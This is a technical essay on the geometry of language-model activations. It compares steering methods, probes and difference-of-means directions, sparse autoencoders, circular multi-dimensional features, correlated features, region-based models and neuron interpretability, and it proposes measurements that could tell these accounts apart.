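Some steering methods try to keep activations within their usual range. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. It reduces the activations to their main directions of variance, fits an ellipsoid that contains 95% of the activations from prompts with the target behaviour, and pushes each activation as far as it can without leaving the ellipsoid. Over seven datasets and six models, its average rank among four methods was 1.67, compared with 2.52 for a fixed strength of 1.5 and 3.07 for a fixed strength of 1. The larger fixed strength did better on average in every model, so an even larger one might have narrowed the gap.

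This success is little evidence for or against spikes, because an ellipsoid has none. Every point on the line between two activations inside the ellipsoid is also inside it, so the method accepts the interpolations that Heimersheim expected to be out of distribution. *Genesis Steering* (2026) makes a similar assumption, that the density of activations falls off smoothly in ellipsoidal shells around their average.

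In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead followed a curve through the data. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Moving along the curve shifted the model's prediction through neighbouring days in order, while moving in a straight line made it jump between non-neighbouring days. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens were more likely than any single answer. For days, months, letters and ages, the outputs along straight paths were 2.6 to 3.0 times as far from natural outputs as those along the curve.

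Straight lines can therefore leave the data even when they add very few features. If each day had its own feature, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would have only one more active feature than either end, and would easily stay within the soft limit. The midpoint would leave the data because it combines features in an unusual way, or because the days lie on a curve that can't be described by a list of separate features. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gives a similar example with a model that predicts numbers from a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the predicted distribution too wide by the time its mean reached 500.

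### Refutation or tolerance?

The vectors that steer successfully are often short, and a good difference-of-means vector may consist mostly of one feature, so these results don't refute the prediction about long vectors made of many inactive features.

The results suggest that models tolerate some unwanted features. Braun derived vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well. Much of the difference between them apparently had little effect on the target behaviour, though it may have affected fluency or other behaviour.

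There is also little sign of an extra penalty for leaving the allowed region. Sadeghi and Becker compared many directions for the same concept, scaling each so that all disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. They could predict which directions would steer best by assuming that only the part of a push along the difference of means affects the behaviour, and they needed no term for the number of features involved.

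### What an ideal probe would show

A probe aligned with a rare feature should read 1 when the feature is active at its usual strength. The table shows how often interference alone would look like a signal, assuming the interference follows a bell curve. It uses the earlier estimate of interference, √(k/d), with 100 active features and the widths of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

| | d = 768 | d = 2,304 |
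|---|---|---|
| Typical interference | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Tokens scoring beyond ±0.25 without the feature | 49% | 23% |
| Tokens scoring above 0.5 without the feature | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| False alarms among scores above 0.5, if the feature is active on 1% of tokens | 90% | 45% |

In the smaller model, about half of all tokens would get a score at least a quarter as large as a real signal (beyond ±0.25). This makes Heimersheim's observation that scores are non-negligible on most tokens less surprising for a model of this size. Interference should explain much less in wider models, since only about 11% of tokens would get scores that large at 4,096 dimensions.

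The scores of real probes vary more than this. Sadeghi and Becker used the difference of means as a probe for truthfulness and sentiment. A random example with the concept scored higher than a random example without it 60–89% of the time. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, the spread within each group is 0.58 to 2.8 times the gap between their averages. Random interference at 4,096 dimensions would give a ratio of 0.16. Either the concepts are much weaker than typical features, or something besides random interference affects the scores.

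### Why the best probe is not the feature direction

A small example shows how a probe aligned with a feature can perform badly. Heimersheim used a similar example from Marks and Tegmark's paper *The Geometry of Truth* to explain why probing and steering need different directions.

Suppose activations lie in a plane. Truth has the direction t = (1, 0), with strength +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A second feature, say how formal the statement is, has the direction f = (0.6, 0.8). Its strength s varies independently of truth, averages zero and is typically about 2 in size. The activation is

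a = ±t + s·f

The difference of means is 2t, so it recovers the truth direction exactly. But projecting onto t gives ±1 + 0.6s, and the 0.6s term typically adds an error of 1.2. A direction at right angles to f, such as w = (0.8, −0.6), gives ±0.8 whatever the value of s, so it separates true from false perfectly even though it points 37° away from t.

The same direction is worse for steering, because w = 1.25t − 0.75f. Pushing along it makes a statement more true in the model's representation but also less formal. If formality were a sparse feature and inactive, the push would give it a negative strength. With thousands of features, the best probe could contain small corrections for many of them, so it would be more likely than the feature direction to push an activation out of the allowed region.

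Sadeghi and Becker tested this difference with a family of directions

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, Σ is the covariance within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. For small λ, the direction avoids dimensions in which activations vary a lot for other reasons. As λ grows, it approaches the plain difference of means.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension. At that setting, examples with the concept outscored examples without it 96–98% of the time. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that value, which brings the direction closer to the difference of means. The best λ for steering was at least as large as the best λ for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

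For truthfulness, the best probe had 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means when their side effects were equal, but for sentiment it steered about as well. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27–56% better, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when probing and steering used matching texts.

If interference came from many random directions and spread evenly over the space, Σ would be a multiple of I, every w(λ) would point in the same direction, and no probe could beat the difference of means. The large improvement therefore shows that much of the unwanted variation lies in particular directions that a probe can avoid. This variation could come from a few strong features, correlated groups of features, or a smooth but uneven cloud.

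The two directions are sometimes similar. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), logistic-regression probes for compassion had cosine similarities of 0.98 and 0.99 to the difference of means in two models. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. In the truth example above, the cosine similarity was 0.8, but the two directions performed very differently as probes.

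*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) supports using the difference of means to specify a concept. In tests on Waterbirds, an image dataset whose backgrounds give misleading clues about the type of bird, results improved steadily as the direction moved from the best probe to the difference of means.

### Why scores are rarely close to zero

The difference between the two directions supports Heimersheim's suggestion that a probe reads several features at once. A probe along the feature direction also responds to every feature that overlaps with that direction, such as formality in the example. A probe that corrects for the strongest of these can still respond to others, because it can't be at right angles to more than d − 1 independent directions.

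A feature that is always on is a weaker explanation. At constant strength, it would shift all the scores by the same amount, so its strength would have to vary from token to token to produce a broad spread. The dense directions that SAEs find, such as those for position in a sentence, do vary in this way, but they seem too few to account for most probes unless probes are especially likely to include them.

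Correlated features could make scores graded. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, a Christmas probe will give moderate scores to texts about December. Suppose an SAE entry has 2.5% of the total strength and overlaps with all the other active entries by 0.29, the average Giglemiani and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. The other entries would add about 28% of the total strength to its score, 11 times its own contribution. This is an extreme case, because entries active together probably overlap more than other entries do, and an offset can remove any part of the added score that stays constant. But it shows that estimates that assume random directions can be far too low.

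Some properties may be continuous. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) describes measuring sentiment by projecting a sentence's representation onto a sentiment direction, with more extreme scores meaning stronger sentiment. We would want such a measure to give a smooth range of scores. That range conflicts with the spiky picture only if sentiment is supposed to be absent from most tokens. If nearly every sentence has some sentiment, the feature is dense.

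A single coordinate that dominates the variance of the activations could also make a probe give every token a large score, whether or not the concept is present. *Don't Ask* (2026) describes a model with such a coordinate. Unless the researchers rescaled the coordinates, the separation between the two ends of a concept collapsed or changed sign over whole ranges of layers.

### Published histograms

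Most probe scores come from datasets that can't test the predicted peak at zero. Sadeghi and Becker's 2,000 Yelp reviews were half positive and half negative, and every answer in their truthfulness data was true or false. Braun likewise compares the distributions of positive and negative examples along the steering vector. A good probe should produce two groups of scores on such data whether or not activations are sparse. To see a peak at zero, researchers need scores on ordinary text, where the concept is usually absent.

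Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published histograms that come closer. They projected activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B onto the dictionary directions of SAEs with an L0 (number of active entries) of 10, 200, 750 or 2,000. Each histogram had a roughly bell-shaped peak around zero, which was much wider at an L0 of 10 or 2,000 than at 200. They interpret the extra width as a sign that dictionary entries mix several features, which fits the behaviour of their synthetic data.

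At an L0 of 750, the peak was narrower still, but a large hump of high scores also appeared. This resembles the predicted peak with a separate group to one side, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think some entries had become purer at this setting while others had become more mixed. The histograms pool all the entries, so they can't show whether any one entry produces both the peak and the hump. The paper also didn't compare the results with an equally uneven Gaussian cloud.

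In their experiments, probing with a few SAE entries worked best at an L0 of about 200. If that is close to the true number of active features, the typical interference expected in Gemma 2 2B is about 0.29 instead of 0.21, and the expected share of tokens scoring above 0.5 by chance rises from 0.8% to about 4.5%.

When an SAE entry is active, its strengths seldom form a clearly separate group. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark of 205 hand-picked SAE entries, includes only five with two peaks in their distribution of strengths and lists these as a statistical quirk. Because the entries weren't chosen at random, we can't estimate from them how common two-peaked entries are, but the small number suggests that a continuous tail is more typical than an on-off signal. Heimersheim also remarked that the scores an SAE computes before its ReLU are not distributed as superposition would suggest, though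 he gave no figures.

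## Other accounts of the shape: manifolds, clusters and correlated features

Probe scores often vary smoothly, and the strengths of SAE entries seldom divide into on and off, so a list of separate directions may be too simple a description of activation space. Some researchers keep the sparse picture but allow features to have more dimensions or to be arranged according to their correlations. Others describe activations by the region they lie in, or in terms of the model's own neurons. These accounts differ on where activations can lie, but much of the evidence so far is consistent with all of them.

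### Features with more than one dimension

The best-known challenge to the idea that features are one-dimensional is the circle formed by the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) calls a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into simpler parts. Those parts could be independent quantities, and the paper suggests latitude and longitude as an example. They could also be alternatives that never occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A circle can't be split into independent quantities because a point's horizontal position narrows down its vertical position.

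Engels and colleagues searched for such features by grouping SAE entries with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and scoring how irreducible each result was. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century each formed a circle in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th, although a second way of combining the scores put the months at 105th. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

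Larger models use these circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues changed only the circular part of the activation at the day's token and set the rest to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model calculates with it.

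If features have several dimensions, the allowed region is still a union of subspaces, but the subspaces are larger. We can apply Fletcher and colleagues' formula for the least average error on random points to this case, using 100 active features and the same model sizes as before.

| Dimensions per feature | d = 768, 20,000 features | d = 2,304, 16,384 features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 48% |
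| 2 | 5.1% | 41% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 30% |

In the wider model, most of the space remains outside the allowed region even with four dimensions per feature. In the smaller model, the formula no longer rules out an allowed region that covers nearly the whole space. But both results assume 100 active features, regardless of each feature's dimension. If the 100 active SAE entries are instead fragments of 25 four-dimensional features, each subspace still has 100 dimensions, as it would with 100 one-dimensional features, but there are far fewer possible subspaces, so the allowed region shrinks. It shrinks further if each feature fills only a curve inside its subspace.

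A defender of sparse directions can describe the days of the week as seven ordinary features that happen to lie in a plane and never occur together. The activations fit this description quite well, because they mostly fell into seven clumps with nothing in between. Strictly speaking, seven separate points don't meet the definition of an irreducible feature, because a line through any two of them leaves out the other five.

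Engels and colleagues therefore tried phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". In Mistral, the representation of the first shifted towards Sunday and that of the second towards Tuesday. Seven directions, one for each day, can still account for this, since adding a weak Sunday feature to a strong Monday feature would produce the same shift. But they don't explain the order of the days, because the sparse picture doesn't require Tuesday to lie next to Monday.

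Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists many other curved structures, including smooth surfaces of colour in image models and a tree of life in a genomic model. It calls the evidence for them "abundant and undeniable". These examples show that curved structures exist, but a collection of striking cases isn't enough to estimate what share of a language model's features are curved.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

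An ordinary SAE can represent a circle only by dividing it into pieces, each covered by a different entry. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE can use only one entry for each point, with a strength that can't be negative. It then takes 32 entries to keep every point on the circle within 0.1 of the nearest ray. If the SAE could use two entries at once, with either sign, two perpendicular axes would describe the whole plane exactly.

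Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature fills part of a D-dimensional subspace and only k < D entries may represent it at a time, then the number of entries needed grows at least in proportion to

(1/ε)^((D − k)/k)

where ε is the largest distance allowed. With one entry at a time, halving the error doubles the requirement for a plane and multiplies it by eight for a four-dimensional feature.

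The standard sparsity penalty encourages this splitting even when the SAE could use a full set of axes. Representing a point of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular axes takes a strength of about 0.71 on each, or 1.41 in total. An extra entry pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any such direction lowers the loss, as long as the penalty isn't too large. Their proof applies to SAEs that penalize total strength, not to those that fix the number of active entries.

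One alternative gives each feature a small group of directions and limits the number of active groups. An experiment on GPT-2 small compared 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active, to SAEs that also had 24,576 directions, with 120 active entries.

| | Groups of six | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | at most 68.9% |
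| Score for one-sentence explanations | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

The first row measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, where 0% is the score when zeros replace it. The unrecovered share is three to four times as large with groups, although the percentages are close. For the second row, Dalili and Mahdavi gave both methods the same budget, one group or up to six entries per family.

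Grouped dictionaries, which model multi-dimensional features, reconstruct activations slightly worse than ordinary SAEs, but they allow far fewer combinations. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 groups out of 4,096, compared with 10³²⁸ ways to choose 120 entries out of 24,576. By Fletcher's formula, the grouped dictionary must miss at least 41% of a random point on average, while the bound for the ordinary one is 6%. Because the grouped dictionary covers a much smaller region, its nearly equal score is better evidence of structure than the ordinary SAEs' score. An uneven Gaussian cloud could again explain some of this result, so the comparison needs a control for it.

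Block-sparse featurizers apply the same idea to vision models. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun gave each block 16 dimensions and measured its stable rank, an estimate of how many dimensions it uses in practice. Most of the 32,000 blocks from the image model DINOv3 had a stable rank between two and four. In one block, activations changed smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top.

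This is the closest thing to a survey of feature dimensions, but language may differ. Fel and colleagues note that images are projections of a three-dimensional world, which could explain the low dimensions they found. A block can also have a stable rank above 1 without containing an irreducible multidimensional feature, if it combines several one-dimensional features that often occur together. They also grant that SAEs split curved features into many entries rather than losing them, and that these entries can be recombined afterwards. If so, the sparse picture describes the correct region but uses more pieces than it needs.

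### Where the directions sit

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Jake Mendel argues more broadly from the circles that superposition doesn't fully explain activation space. Suppose we had a perfect SAE and a perfect verbal description of every feature. We could tell a colleague which features are active on every text, and they could build a replica of the activation space by giving the features any nearly orthogonal directions. If superposition were a full explanation, the replica would work as well as the original. But the replica's days of the week would be scattered at random, so a model that adds days by moving round a circle couldn't use it.

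We could also include the list of directions, but Mendel considers this cheating because a table of millions of numbers is no more of an explanation than the model's weights. He also points to maps of SAE directions, in which related features are close together. If the positions carried no information, these maps should look like noise. His other evidence is that one entry in a small dictionary splits into several similar entries in a larger one.

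Mendel's argument doesn't change the region where superposition allows activations to lie, because the same directions span the same subspaces whether or not anyone can explain their positions. It becomes a rival account only if a new theory replaces superposition instead of adding to it, which Mendel thinks quite likely. He imagines a space where distance corresponds to difference in meaning, so a sentence about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and others about blue things. An SAE trained on that space might find a "boat" entry and a "blue" entry because the data clusters that way, even though the space is organised by similarity and has no separate "boat" and "blue" parts.

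Correlations between features might explain where the directions lie. Mendel considers this possibility in a more sophisticated version of the replica test, in which the colleague also learns how often features occur together. An experiment has now tested this explanation for the months of the year.

### When interference helps

Elhage's toy models mostly had features that occurred independently, so interference was noise for the ReLU to remove. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real word statistics. They divided Wikipedia text into blocks of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared in each, leaving out words like "the". The network had to compress these 10,000 on-off features into fewer dimensions and recover them.

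The directions for the months formed a circle. January appears with December and February more often than with August, and the network gave similar directions to words that appear together. As in the earlier example, "December" therefore helped to recover "Christmas" when both were present. When all twelve months were present without "Christmas", their contributions nearly cancelled, so the network didn't output "Christmas" by mistake.

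"Beatles" is a more extreme case. The network could hardly recover the word when it appeared alone. It did much better in real text, because words that occur with "Beatles" supplied most of the signal. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples containing the word. A negative offset and the ReLU kept the network from reconstructing "Beatles" in similar contexts where the word was absent.

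This arrangement can work with smaller weights. Filtering out interference requires each direction to have a length of about 1, so the squared lengths of 10,000 directions add up to about 10,000. Using correlations to reconstruct the words from 1,000 dimensions can reduce the total to 1,000. Weight decay, which is standard in language model training, penalises large weights and therefore favours using correlations. Prieto and colleagues found that clusters of related words faded as the network got more dimensions but came back when they added weight decay.

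Correlations shrink the allowed region because most combinations of features rarely occur. Suppose the 20,000 features in GPT-2 small fall into 20 topics of 1,000, and the 100 active features always come from just two topics. The number of possible subspaces drops from 10²⁷² to about 10¹⁷³, and the minimum average error for a random point rises from 9.8% to 19%. A 10% tolerance, which by this formula excluded almost nothing before, would become a real restriction. Correlations would also explain why Giglemiani and colleagues found weaker plateaus around artificial activations made of unrelated entries. For example, a network that relies on context to recover "Beatles" will get the word wrong in a context where it never appears.

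*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) illustrates a stricter kind of dependence with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors point to the corners of a triangle in a plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. Five features make ten possible pairs, but if each game has exactly one outcome, only six of those pairs occur, and the activations are the six corners of a triangular prism. The paper distinguishes this kind of sharing, which reflects how the outcomes are related, from sharing that only saves space, as when marine biology and abstract algebra use the same dimensions because they rarely occur together. An SAE would return five directions in either case.

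Prieto's result mostly supports the sparse-directions account, because it reproduces the circle of months using only linear features and their correlations. But it also weakens the case for spikes, because the simplest way to exploit correlations, principal component analysis, doesn't use sparsity. In one of Prieto's networks, with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while recovering another 4,073 required a nonlinear one. The frequent words could be part of a smooth, uneven cloud, with spikes only for the rarer ones.

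Correlations also can't explain every circle or map. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to output the direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no pair occurred more often than any other. The network still laid the cities out as a map. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the two dimensions that encoded the coordinates, and to 22% when they removed those two. They call features like these coordinates value-coding, as opposed to presence-coding features, such as whether a word is present. A coordinate is a linear feature, but it need not be zero on most inputs, so each coordinate adds a dimension to the allowed region whenever the input involves its subject.

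These networks are small, and each has only one task. A language model has to predict the next token, which may favor different arrangements than reconstructing a list of words does.

### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq gives a counterexample to the assumption of completeness, that activations are the sum of their features. In his example, a model has 1,000 animal features, each rarely active and with its own direction. All 1,000 directions lie in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Some parts of the model read the animal directions, for instance to retrieve the fact that elephants live in Africa. Other parts read the attribute directions, for instance to infer that a furry animal may be a problem for someone with allergies. The size direction also represents the size of houses and economies.

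Every feature here is a single number that a dot product can read, at least approximately. But the features don't add up to the activation. We can check this with two attributes. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and elephant (0.8, −0.6), meaning large and not furry. When the text mentions an elephant, the activation is (0.8, −0.6), and the readings are 1 for elephant, 0.8 for size and −0.6 for furriness. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding them up gives

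1·(0.8, −0.6) + 0.8·(1, 0) − 0.6·(0, 1) = (1.6, −1.2)

This sum is twice the activation, because the elephant term alone equals the activation and so do the two attribute terms together. We could halve every strength to correct the sum, but then the strengths in the dictionary would no longer match what the model reads.

If a model represents animals using 50 attributes, the number of active features depends on whether we count animals or attributes. A dictionary of animals describes an elephant with one active feature, but describes size as a mixture of many animals. A dictionary of attributes has a single feature for size, but needs about 50 features to describe an elephant. With either dictionary, some simple part of the model's computation will look complicated.

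An obvious objection is that this model has no real concept of an elephant. If an elephant is only its attributes, then the attributes are the true features and "elephant" just names a common combination. A model that could tell a tiny, pink, furry elephant from a tiny, pink, furry rabbit would need a separate label for each animal, and the labels and attributes together would add up to the activation, as the sparse picture requires. Bushnaq answers that some parts of the model respond to the elephant direction in particular, whatever we call it, and that describing them by attributes hides this. He also suggests a version in which half of the animals' dimensions hold attributes and the other half are random, and thinks it would raise much the same problem.

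The geometry depends on how freely the attributes vary. If the subspace only ever holds one of the 1,000 animals at a time, its activations lie on 1,000 rays and are very spiky. If attributes such as size and furriness also vary independently, activations can fill all 50 dimensions. One such subspace would add at most 50 dimensions to an activation, but ten at once could add 500, five times the 100 active features in the earlier examples.

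The counterexample also complicates the comparison between single features and mixtures. In 50 dimensions, two random animal directions have a typical overlap of 0.14, so a push along "size" changes most animal readings only slightly, and error correction for animals would remove those changes. But "size" is also a feature for other parts of the model, which should respond to it fully. The measured exponent would therefore depend on which later computation dominates the response. No one has shown how common such overlapping sets of features are in real models.

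### Regions with their own directions

The accounts so far add up contributions from directions or subspaces that are the same everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide activation space into regions and give each region its own few directions. They use an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analyzers. An activation in region r is

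a = μᵣ + Wᵣz + noise

where μᵣ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wᵣ are its local directions and z gives the position along them. They trained versions with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and from Gemma 2 2B. K-means clustering, which did surprisingly well on Pythia, supplied the starting centres.

Some regions were narrow. One covered the word "National" in different contexts, and one of its local directions separated sports leagues from other uses. Other regions were broad, such as one for film genres, which had local directions for fantasy, television series and spy stories. Neighbouring regions often had related themes, so a concept like emotion spanned several of them.

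The model doesn't require activations to lie close to these regions, because it includes noise in every coordinate, and whatever a region's ten directions miss counts as noise. If activations did have to lie close, the allowed region would be tiny, consisting of 32,000 flat patches with ten dimensions each. Even if we extended every patch to the full subspace containing it, a random point in 2,304 dimensions would be at least 96% outside.

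Shafran and colleagues compared their 8,000-region models with public SAEs by the share of each reconstruction that was interpretable, with each part weighted by its length. The regions scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29. These scores are hard to compare directly because a region's reconstruction has only two parts, the centre and the local offset, and the two methods were judged differently. People judged whether the offset placed an activation among similar texts, while a language model judged whether the existing description of each SAE entry fitted the context. The score also doesn't measure what a reconstruction leaves out.

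The practical tests are more informative. One measures whether a method can find the part of an activation that holds a particular fact, so that changing this part changes the model's answer. On Gemma, the regions scored 86% for the continent a city is in, and the SAEs scored 72%. The regions did just as well with their centres alone, which suggests that cities on different continents lie in different places. But on a task about the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy on Gemma fell from 80% to 39% without the local directions. The regions had one advantage over the SAEs, because Shafran and colleagues trained the regions on the benchmark's own training data and took the SAE scores from earlier work.

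For steering, they moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre and scored the output on both fluency and how well it matched the concept. The median score was roughly double that of SAE steering on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, except at one layer. One possible reason, on the spiky picture, is that adding a long vector leaves the old features in place and makes the new one abnormally strong, while moving towards a centre weakens the old features and ends at a typical activation. Steering with SAE entries while also weakening the others would show how much of the advantage comes from the regions themselves.

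A sparse sum of directions would also produce regions. If a few features are much stronger than the rest, activations that share their strongest feature will form a cluster, and the weaker features will appear as variation within it. But regions are an inefficient way to represent combinations of features. Twenty independent on-off features have about a million combinations. A dictionary needs only 20 entries to represent them all, while a model with 32,000 regions of ten directions each would have to learn the same ten or so features again in every region. The success of these models therefore suggests either that features combine much less freely than in the sparse picture, or that the benchmarks mostly depend on a few strong features.

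Shafran's regions, where activations are common, also differ from the stable regions of the plateau experiments, where the output stays the same. The two kinds of region may coincide, but no published work has compared their borders.

### Clear neurons and the residual stream

Nick Cammarata's evidence that most neurons have a clear meaning includes estimates for a modern model, Qwen3-32B, as well as the figures for GPT-2 XL. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes the Qwen estimates at length. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with smaller related ones, and another 7% had two. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* puts the unexplained remainder at 2–4%.

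Whether a neuron has one job or several depends largely on what counts as one job. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which would also explain its response to foxes and flames. Another neuron, in a language model, responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one meaning that branched into related ones during training. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda objects that this definition of one job is too loose and that several of the examples still look like mixtures.

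Even if every neuron had a clear meaning, we still wouldn't know the shape of the activations in the residual stream. Halfway through GPT-2 XL, 153,600 neurons could have written to a stream of 1,600 dimensions. If just over 1% of them were substantially active on a token, there would be 1,600 active directions, enough to span the whole space, so the activations could still fill it.

One advantage of clear neurons would be that they leave no unexplained remainder in the MLP layers' contribution to the stream, which is exactly the sum of each neuron's output times its direction, plus a constant. The embedding and the attention layers contribute the rest. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE entries, but to determine the allowed region we would need to know how many neurons across all earlier layers are active enough to matter. A small number would support the spiky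 picture with directions that nobody had to learn from data. With a large number, the stream could be spiky only if the neurons' outputs combined into a few features or cancelled.

### Measurements that would separate them

Most of the results above fit more than one account because each method finds the kind of object it is designed to find. A fairer comparison would measure how many bits each method needs, per activation and for its dictionary, to reach the same error on new text. Separate directions should need the fewest bits if features are one-dimensional and combine freely, blocks if many features are curved, and regions if only a limited set of combinations occurs. Fel and colleagues report shorter descriptions with blocks, but in vision models. The comparison would also need a Gaussian cloud as uneven as the activations to serve as a control.

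Comparing local directions is a more specific test. If a feature such as past tense has one direction throughout the space, its local direction should be the same in a region about films as in a region about football. If the two directions differ by more than estimation error, a single dictionary is the wrong description. Shafran and colleagues' trained models are public, so this comparison needs no new training.

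We could also add a direction found in texts about cooking, at its usual strength, to activations from texts about law, where it rarely occurs, and measure the plateau around the new point while keeping the activation's length constant. If features combine freely, the new point should be about as stable as a real activation. If correlations or regions limit which features can go together, it should be less stable, and the more rarely the features occur together, the less stable it should be. Giglemiani and colleagues' results with artificial activations suggest that such points are less stable, but they changed all the features at once.

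Finally, one could predict the overlap between feature directions from how often the features occur together. If the prediction succeeds, as it did for Prieto's months, sparse, correlated features are enough to explain the arrangement. If related features are arranged in an order that their co-occurrence doesn't predict, as the cities were, the model is probably representing a quantity, and its activations should fill the space between the named examples.
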